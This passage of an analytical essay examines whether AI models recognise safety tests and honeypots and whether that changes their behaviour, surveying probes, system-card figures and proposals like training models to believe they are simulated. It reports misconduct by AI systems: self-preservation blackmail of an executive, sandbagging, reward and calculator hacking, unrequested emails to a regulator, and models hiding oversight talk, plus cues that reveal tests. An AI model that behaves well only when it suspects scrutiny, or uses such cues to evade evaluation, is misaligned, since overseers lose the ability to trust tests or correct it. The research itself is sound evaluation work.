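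Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would recognise reality with great confidence. The real world is large and detailed enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, since its physics allowed primates to evolve and primates could build an AI, whereas the rules of the computer game Minecraft couldn't produce an AI. The real world also contains vastly more computing power than the AI needs to run, while most simulated environments are much smaller than the AI inside them. And its physical laws are simple enough for it to look like a complete world, while a simulation tends to look like a video game with an AI added.

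They also expect the real world to respond in ways that developers wouldn't have the resources to fake. Suppose the AI uses its full intelligence to make a trade on the stock market, and human-level traders make a billion more trades in response over the next day. Developers could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but it would be far harder to invent how a whole market of intelligent people would react to a superintelligent move.

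The market argument works only if the model is superhuman. A current model's trade would look much like anyone else's, and the model couldn't study a billion responses to it. Developers only have to simulate what the model inspects, but a more capable model can inspect more, so they have to simulate more.

Present models can already follow the explanation of their own origin, because they have read about neural networks and AI companies, but it doesn't help them much in telling a simulation from the real world. The contrast with Minecraft depends on an AI having learned about its surroundings from inside a toy world. A language model trained on web pages learned about the real world before it entered the simulation, so it has the same explanation available in the simulated shoe shop as in the real one. The argument from simple physics helps a refund assistant even less, because the assistant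 sees messages and order records and can't run a physics experiment.

Computing power is easier to check, at least for an agent that can run programs. But developers can run tests on the same machines as real work, so the speed of a machine is little evidence that the work is real. The agent may learn more by asking a tool to multiply two fifty-digit numbers and then working through the multiplication itself. A wrong answer would suggest that something, such as a language model, had made up the tool's output, but the customers could still be simulated even if the answer were right.

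The reply is therefore convincing against plans to deceive a superintelligence with nested simulations, but it applies less well to present models, whose tests can look very much like real use. A model with a single reply to write, as in OpenAI's test with real ChatGPT conversations, can't measure the size of its world or see how a market responds. Developers can easily keep it in doubt without nested simulations, but safety depends least on doubt in such cases, because the model can't take control of anything.

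### The possibility of a larger simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might still wonder whether the whole universe is a simulation run by beings outside it. They reply that this worry would have little to do with any simulations its developers had put it through, and that the AI would have no particular reason to think such beings cared how it treated people. It would have to weigh the tiny chance that they did against the resources people control on its home planet, which would be very useful early in its expansion. It would also have to consider opposite possibilities that are just as remote, such as an alien who would be upset if it didn't kill everyone.

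This answer assumes that the remote possibilities roughly cancel out. *A neglected alignment strategy*, another forum post, suggests why they might not. It would be sensible for any civilisation able to deploy a superintelligence to run many simulations first to test whether it was aligned. The most likely simulators would then be ones who cared a great deal about how the AI treated its creators. If they ran 999 tests for every real release, and the AI couldn't tell a test from a real release, it should be 99.9% sure that it was in a test.

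That would give an AI with modest goals a strong reason to cooperate, but the paperclip maximiser would take over at the same level of confidence. The figure also depends on tests that a superintelligence can't distinguish from reality. Present developers have no prospect of building such tests, so the AI would have to believe that someone much more advanced had built them.

Such an audience also may not want what the AI's developers want. In a later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that a "cosmic host" may have its own norms, and that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that follows those norms. He warns that it could be unwise to insist that human norms prevail at all costs.

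### Simulation Theology

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes training AI to believe that it is in a simulation. Its "Simulation Theology" holds that an all-seeing optimiser runs our universe to train humanity, much as engineers train robots in simulators before giving them physical bodies. In this worldview, an AI that harmed people would defeat the purpose of the simulation. The optimiser would then probably intervene or shut the simulation down, and the AI would cease to exist.

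Each part of the worldview is meant to rule out a kind of misconduct. The training requires people to live free and varied lives, so the AI has reason not to enslave them or make their lives alike. AI minds can't leave the simulation as human ones can, so the AI gains nothing by taking humanity's place. The AI doesn't know exactly what the optimiser is measuring, so trying to game the measure is risky.

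Habdank's analogy is religious belief in people with psychopathic traits. He cites research in which those who believed in inescapable monitoring and punishment behaved much less antisocially than those who didn't. He acknowledges that the pattern varies between groups, for example by gender, and that it may not carry over to machines. Even in people, the correlation doesn't show that teaching the belief would change behavior.

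Habdank tested nothing. He doesn't claim that the theology is true, only that training an AI to believe it might reduce deception, and he reports no experiment on that claim. He proposes four stages of testing:

1. Fine-tune existing models, such as Llama, on scenarios that use the belief, and measure how honest they are.
2. Use tools for reading a model's internal workings to look for the concepts involved.
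3. Write the belief into the principles that developers train a model to follow.
4. Include it in pretraining.

Any such experiment would need a comparison model trained on a similar amount of text that gives ordinary reasons for good conduct. Training on Anthropic's ethical-advice conversations removed nearly all the misaligned behaviour in its tests without appealing to simulators. There would be little reason to prefer a theology about simulators unless it did better than that.

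An AI's belief that it might be in a simulation could prove as brittle as the implausible beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted. Habdank himself notes that an AI might only pretend to believe, and that a superintelligent one might prefer a simpler explanation of the world or find loopholes in this one. The scheme also works only if the AI wants to survive. He expects capable systems to want this anyway, because an AI can't achieve its goals after someone shuts it down. But the training might instil that wish in a system that lacked it, and that system might then resist when its developers tried to turn it off.

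### Good behaviour that shows little

Cannell wants to keep beliefs like this one away from his simulated agents, because researchers couldn't tell whether an agent that hoped for a reward in an afterlife really cared about other agents. They could inspect its mind, but doing so for every important decision might take too many resources.

He would therefore design worlds whose cultures don't expect a divine judgement of how people treat each other. This is difficult because human societies have tended to develop such beliefs, though he takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism. If that proved impossible, the simulated religion could judge people by rules unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, reserved one paradise for people who died from lightning, drowning or certain diseases. Belief in an afterlife wouldn't invalidate the test as long as how people treat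 others doesn't affect who gets there.

The same conflict exists among the control methods in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom discusses anthropic capture alongside incentive methods, which work only if the AI expects consequences. He lists honeypots separately, as tests that developers may run without the AI's knowledge. One is an "Ethernet port of Eden", which looks like an internet connection but shuts the AI down. An AI that expects to be judged will leave the port alone whatever its goals are.

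Suppose a developer's training methods produce honest refund assistants half the time and opportunists the other half. When given a refund tool that appears to keep no log, an opportunist that thinks nobody is watching sends money to the wrong account 40% of the time, while an honest assistant never does. The developer gives one assistant ten such opportunities, and it takes none of them. If its choices were independent, an opportunist would refrain all ten times with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer can be more than 99% sure that the assistant is honest.

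Now suppose the assistant suspects it is still in a simulation, and this suspicion cuts an opportunist's rate of misuse to 2%. Customers and the shop are much safer while the suspicion lasts. But an opportunist now passes all ten tests with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the assistant passes them all, the chance that it is an opportunist is still about 45%, barely lower than before the tests.

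The developer could test the assistant without the suspicion that it is in a simulation and add that suspicion just before release. The released assistant would then differ from the tested one, though perhaps by less than it would after Millidge's sim-to-real stage.

The suspicion could also make an assistant behave worse, because an assistant that expects to be judged has a reason to do whatever it thinks will be rewarded. If the reward model in the training shop gave higher scores to warm but false promises, an assistant that thought it was still in training would have a reason to make them to real customers. It might also take less care with a customer it thought was simulated, since nobody would have to pay a refund.

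Even if the suspicion had only good effects, safety would depend on a false belief that the model may correct. The belief has to last through every opportunity for serious harm, so the protection could fail if the model became confident even once that it was deployed. In a system with a lasting memory, small clues could build that confidence over months of work. If the opportunist decided that the shop was real, it would go back to misusing the tool 40% of the time, and the developer would have had no warning from its test record.

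A true belief doesn't have this weakness. If the shop really reviews a random tenth of the assistant's refunds, any investigation by the assistant will only confirm that somebody may be looking. But the threat of review deters an assistant only if it stands to lose something when people discover its misconduct. It may deter the assistant from paying refunds to the wrong account, but not from a takeover that leaves nobody able to respond.

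## Can today's models tell tests from real use?

Researchers have three ways to measure whether a model recognizes a test. They ask it, count how often it mentions a test in its reasoning, and look for signs of recognition in its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Asking covers only the weakest sense of recognition, while counting shows whether the model mentions the possibility without being asked. Activations may show recognition that the model never puts into words, but they are harder to interpret. None of these methods shows whether the model behaves differently as a result.

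### Asking the model

In the usual experiment, a model reads a transcript and says whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic measurement. It tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The score was the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

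The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human upper bound as about 0.92, so in 2025 the models were clearly better than chance but worse overall than people.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They included tests from recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Each of 12 models answered up to five differently worded questions about every transcript, and the share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The human figure is close to 0.89 but came from different transcripts, so the two aren't comparable.

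Models' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motivation behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the time when it was about the conversation's origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can use a task that somebody might really need done.

The writing style of the AI in a transcript also affects how real the transcript seems to models. Six models judged real coding sessions, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote the AI's side explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Some apparent recognition of tests may therefore be a reaction to a particular model's style.

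Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which researchers haven't tested.

### Counting unprompted mentions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search that reasoning for remarks about tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared this method with asking the model directly, using GPT-5.2 for both. They also counted metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody might score or oversee the task when scoring and oversight aren't part of the scenario.

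| Conversations with GPT-5.2 | Called a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Asked afterwards, GPT-5.2 identified every one of the cheating tests. While taking them, it wrote that it was in an alignment test only 1.2% of the time, although it often thought about the scoring. This is a large gap between the first two senses of recognition. (The zeros in the third column are unsurprising, since SWE-bench and AIME measure ability and not alignment.)

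The most recent figures are much higher. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of comparable real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researchers matched tests to real sessions only approximately, but the two ranges do not overlap.

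Rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for a single model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this 2025 model showed suspicion about 13% of the time, by calling out the tester or refusing to answer. Li and colleagues, citing the same model's system card, report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training, presumably on a different set of tests.

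The main weakness of counting written mentions of testing is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or can change the words it uses. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that the company's o3 model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be grading it. They had to read a great deal of its reasoning to notice this.

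Later training can make a model mention oversight less often, and the reason may be unclear. In a test that tempts o3 to falsify logs, its metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% at release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness.

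### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds one from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a user's request for help and the other as part of a test. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives a direction inside the network, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The model doesn't have to produce any text, but researchers need access to its internals, so outsiders can use probes only on models with published weights.

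Anthropic can look inside its own models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It also breaks the results down by turn:

| Evidence that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
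| Clear internal signs, no written mention | 6.5% |
| Written mention, no internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Counting only written mentions of a test would have found 1.1% of turns, about a seventh of the 7.6% with clear written or internal evidence. But the internal method missed most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test (0.8 of the 1.1 percentage points). Both methods are incomplete, so the true rate could be higher than either suggests.

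Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then mentioned tests less often in writing, but its unspoken awareness of them changed little. This is another sign that what a model writes about tests can differ from what it represents internally.

A more basic problem is that probes may respond to a prompt's layout. Researchers usually train them to separate benchmark questions from real chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model rewrite real users' questions as multiple-choice questions or structured exercises. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as tests. It detected none of the test items written as casual conversation. Rewriting real questions in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe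 was responding to layout rather than style.

She then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted real questions and recognised all the conversational test items. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes this as evidence of a genuine signal about context. But one model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote all the reformatted questions, and all the conversational test items came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise those two sources instead. Neither probe classified any harmful requests from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests.

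### What gives a test away

Format also explains much of models' success when they are asked directly whether a transcript comes from a test. When GPT-5.2 judged transcripts for Williams and colleagues, its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model's success at recognising ordinary benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a carefully built simulated world.

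Models can also recognise simulated sessions when the format gives nothing away. The best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a real coding session followed by two possible endings. One was the real ending. In the other, an agent continued the work while a language model made up its tools' responses. GPT-5.4 identified the real ending 88.4% of the time. Some of the clues may have come from the agent, since the simulated ending used a newer model.

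The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 50.5%, about chance. Developers can evidently remove the clues that a particular detector relies on, at least when they have a real session to copy. This is harder for a developer inventing a shoe shop from nothing, and a stronger model might still find clues that GPT-5.4 missed.

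OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists three kinds of clue that models are getting better at spotting: inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. OpenAI adds that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

The refund assistant's training shop could easily contain all three. Its customers' messages might follow one template, each opening with a polite greeting, an order number and a one-sentence complaint. Twenty customers might share four surnames, because language models tend to reuse the same names. The evidence might also be too convenient, such as a single folder containing a refund tool that keeps no log, a manager's password and a note that nobody checks refunds on Fridays. A real shop could have any one of these, but they are much more likely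 to appear together in a shop built as a honeypot.

Transformer reports that internal features Anthropic associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model can't have been reacting to exam formatting, but it may have been recognising a familiar type of story.

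Repetition is another clue. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and the model had clearly mentioned tests in all three. Anthropic therefore assumed that it also recognised the other variants as tests, even where it didn't say so.

Sometimes the task itself leads a model to suspect a test. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while searching the web for the answer to a hard question, noticed that the question was unusually specific. The model considered whether somebody had made it unanswerable on purpose, guessed the wrong benchmark, and eventually identified the right one, BrowseComp. Nobody had suggested that it might be in a test, and it used ordinary research skills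 to find out, much as the LessWrong commenter of 2024 had predicted.

### Mistaking real use for a test

Models can also mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Most of these conversations seemed to come from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, so some of the mistakes were reasonable.

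The rate can be much higher with other material. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models answered "test" about half the time. In the real Codex sessions that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models suggested unprompted that they might be in a test in up to 23.5% of cases. Warnings and restrictions in ordinary work make models suspicious, perhaps because they are common in safety tests.

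Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because real conversations far outnumber tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 99.5% of tests but also 5.38% of real conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 100 tests and 5,375 real conversations, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

When models raise the subject in real use, they don't seem to recognise that the use is real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched samples of real traffic for metagaming, checked the results by hand, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. None of these cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment.

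An agent can also know that it is being tested but be wrong about which systems are part of the test. This possibility became important in 2026, when models under test reached real systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident as focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation. This suggests that the models knew they were being tested, but it doesn't show whether they thought Hugging Face's systems were part of the test.

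### Does recognition grow with ability?

Among models with published weights, larger ones seem to carry a stronger internal signal of whether they are being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, trained probes on four families of models, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the probes' success grew with model size, roughly following a power law. Devbunova's results make this harder to interpret, since larger models may just represent the layout of a benchmark more clearly.

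*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined 11 models and found that the depth of the evaluation-awareness signal in the network shifted with model size in two families but not in a third, for which only two sizes were available. A researcher who always probes at the same relative depth could mistake such a shift for a change in the signal's strength.

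Leading commercial models show a similar trend over time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the newest model from each company had that company's highest AUROC:

| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so this comparison can't show which is responsible.

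The companies' own reports from 2026 mostly agree that models show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes significant evaluation awareness that the models do not always put into words. In November, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to Business Standard, Anthropic also accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

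OpenAI's training of o3 gives more direct evidence of where recognition comes from. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that growing situational awareness might distort its results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later measured this awareness over a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

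The model never mentioned alignment tests during tests of ability, so it wasn't just treating every task as an alignment test. In the log-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the rise wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the commenter's argument in the September 2024 exchange, since training for ability increased recognition of tests as a side effect. But it doesn't quite show that skill at real problems caused the increase. In reinforcement learning, a model can benefit from thinking about the scorer, which wouldn't help it in most real work. If the same model had reached the same ability through imitation, it might have mentioned tests less often.

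Noosphere89's argument is also about models trained almost entirely on text from the simulation. All the models in these studies were trained on large amounts of real text, which contained many examples of how people write and probably some discussion of AI tests. Models trained this way can often recognise a test, and increasingly do so without being asked, but the studies don't show how well the models in Noosphere89's argument would do.

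## Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Honeypots in a simulated world can substitute for Yudkowsky's first critical try only if a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. The prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test rather than as real work.

Suppose the refund assistant misuses the unlogged refund tool in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it takes 80% of the developer's test cases for tests, the measured rate is

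0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the assistant also mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, its rate in the real shop is about 9.6%, more than three times the measured rate. If a new version recognises 95% of the test cases, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. A developer could easily mistake this for progress, although the assistant treats real customers no better than before.

### Sorting runs by what the model said

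Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models in fictional companies, includes the best-known attempt to compare how a model acts when it believes it is being tested with how it acts when it believes the situation is real. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 oversees a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that day. Anthropic added a notice telling the model to decide, before continuing, whether it was in an evaluation or in real deployment.

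| What Claude Opus 4 said | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The scenario is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No decision | 13.8% | Not reported |

The eightfold difference suggests that tests may understate how a model would behave in real use, which is one of Anthropic's readings. But the model itself chose whether to call the scenario real or an evaluation, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. Suppose it approaches half the runs carefully and half hastily. In careful runs it says "evaluation" 90% of the time and blackmails 5% of the time, and in hasty runs it says "evaluation" 30% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. It would then blackmail in 53% of the runs it called real and 19% of those it called evaluations, even though its answer had no effect on what it did. A model might also lean towards or against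 blackmail first, then talk itself into a matching belief about whether the scenario was real.

Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 to 96% of runs, depending on whether the scenario also gave it a goal that clashed with the company's. Anthropic suspects that the model assumes its surroundings are real unless someone raises the question. That may be right, but 55% is still well below 86%, so the notice probably also changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely and closed off the ethical alternatives, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office.

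*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared stated and internal awareness of tests in six open models, prompt by prompt. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the network. Stated awareness may therefore be quite a poor guide to internal awareness when sorting runs.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau describes a model that suspected a test and refused to help intimidate a family. He also describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 noticed that its situation was artificial and still blackmailed the user.

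### Misbehaving for the researchers

A model might even misbehave because it recognises a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that models sometimes act badly to give AI safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. They told several models that they were deployed, then asked whether the interaction was an evaluation. The models still said yes in 15 to 55% of cases. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points.

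A scheming model would be expected to behave well when it suspects a test. If models suspect a test even when told they are deployed, and misbehave anyway, scheming can't fully explain the misbehaviour. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might not always act on its suspicion. They measured suspicion on programming questions and studied misconduct in a separate dataset, so they didn't show both in the same runs.

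When they looked inside an open model, they found that features linked to how someone will rate a response rose most when the model was told it was being monitored, which fits sycophancy. But features linked to getting caught were highly active whether or not it was told this, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. The developer of the refund assistant therefore can't assume that honeypots always understate misconduct. An assistant that misbehaves in one might be dishonest, or it might be playing the part that the story seems to call for.

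### Changing the belief

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selected groups by changing the model's awareness themselves. One way is steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern in the model's activations while it runs. If the pattern is stronger in test prompts than in real ones, subtracting it should make the model less likely to recognise a scenario as a test. Researchers then compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

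Anthropic has used steering to suppress awareness of evaluation in several Claude models before release. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it reported that this modestly increased Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects on other tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of evaluation increased deception more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic hadn't fully resolved the finding before release.

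Most of these effects seem much smaller than the eightfold difference in the blackmail study. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that belief about being tested didn't produce all of that difference. The Opus 4.7 result is a reason to repeat the experiment on every new model.

Steering has its own confounds. Anthropic points out that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how a model recognises misuse. Suppressing that thought could make the model less suspicious of criminals as well as researchers, and the test would then overstate the harm in real use, where the thought would remain. Steering may also fail to remove the model's belief that it is being tested, as with the unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. Strong steering can damage a model. At some settings, one of the open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* returned empty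 responses.

Results from outside the companies are mixed too. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tested whether steering could recover the abilities of models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Steering with individual features of the network had moderate success, while steering with a probe's direction had hardly any effect. The second result could mean that awareness wasn't causing the sandbagging, or that the researchers had found the wrong direction.

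### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to make tests so close to real use that the model can't tell the difference. OpenAI's production evaluations start from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Some use conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception. Williams and colleagues instead take a representative sample, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders count how often the model misbehaves, which gives a forecast that OpenAI can check after release.

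When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests. The method therefore removes most of the difference between tests and real conversations that a model could respond to.

The researchers fixed their forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. Across this and two earlier releases, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They could also compare the method with OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them. The difficult prompts, which show what a model can be provoked into doing rather than how often it will do it, were correct in seven.

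Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, although they did better where behaviour had changed a lot. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace this mainly to differences between the software used in the simulation and in real use, so a large error can arise without the model recognising a test. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

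The method can also catch new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later analysis showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release.

According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a developer can improve coverage by simulating more traffic, without writing more tests. But detecting rare failures takes very large samples. If a million conversations contain no failures of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million (the upper 95% confidence limit). In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to about 300 failures a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

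OpenAI and other companies generally can't share private conversations with outsiders, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public data can therefore support rough independent checks of ordinary chat.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

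Ordinary conversations rarely contain a serious temptation, so some researchers keep the beginning of a real session and invent what happens next. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with agents. A judge compares each test with a session from a separate set of 30 real ones and picks the more realistic. Ten of those 30 contain misbehaviour, so that the judge can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test. The researchers also score the original session in the same way to see whether the invented part made it less realistic.

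When developers have no suitable session to continue, another model has to invent the whole scenario. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, an auditor model writes both the user's messages and the tools' responses. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and chose the one most like real use. They then had a copy of that model compare finished tests with real conversations, and counted how often it ranked the test as more realistic. If the tests were indistinguishable from real conversations, this would happen 50% of the time.

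| Model under test | Ordinary audits | Refined audits | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The refined audits also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so the results don't establish that three of the models had been behaving well because they recognised the tests. Sonnet 4.6 refused in ordinary audits, which tended to state the harm openly. When the refined audits hid the harm in routine work, it often went along after noticing the problem in its own reasoning. GPT-5.5's misconduct in ordinary audits had largely consisted of drastic steps nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could reach no one in the company, a situation the refined audits no longer created.

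More realism can therefore raise or lower the measured rate for reasons unrelated to awareness. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar tool for Google's Gemini agents. Researchers using Gram found that realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing, so the agents seem to have sabotaged mainly when the test pushed them towards it.

The refined audits still fall far short of 50%, and the dramatic stories are only part of the problem. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, the best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Refinement also gives researchers less control over what they test, because a more lifelike scenario tends to drift away from the danger they wanted to examine. And because the model under test helps choose the drafts, a scheming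 model could pick ones it knew how to recognise, though the team saw no sign of a model doing this.

Some evaluators have responded by relying less on such tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. After Claude Opus 4.8 showed more awareness of being tested than recent models, Anthropic turned to trial use inside the company and to sandboxes that it believed the model couldn't tell from real use. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong commentary, describes this as accepting that the usual evaluations are mostly useless. That seems too strong, because tests that a model recognises can still expose failures that occur whether or not it thinks it is being watched.

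### What repeated trials can correct

Noosphere89's many-shot argument works well for failures of that kind. A model that flatters users, misreports its work or misreads a policy will do so in tests as well as in use. Developers can find the failure, change the training, test again, and compare their forecast with what happens after release. Calculator hacking is an example, since the same behaviour appeared in simulated and real traffic.

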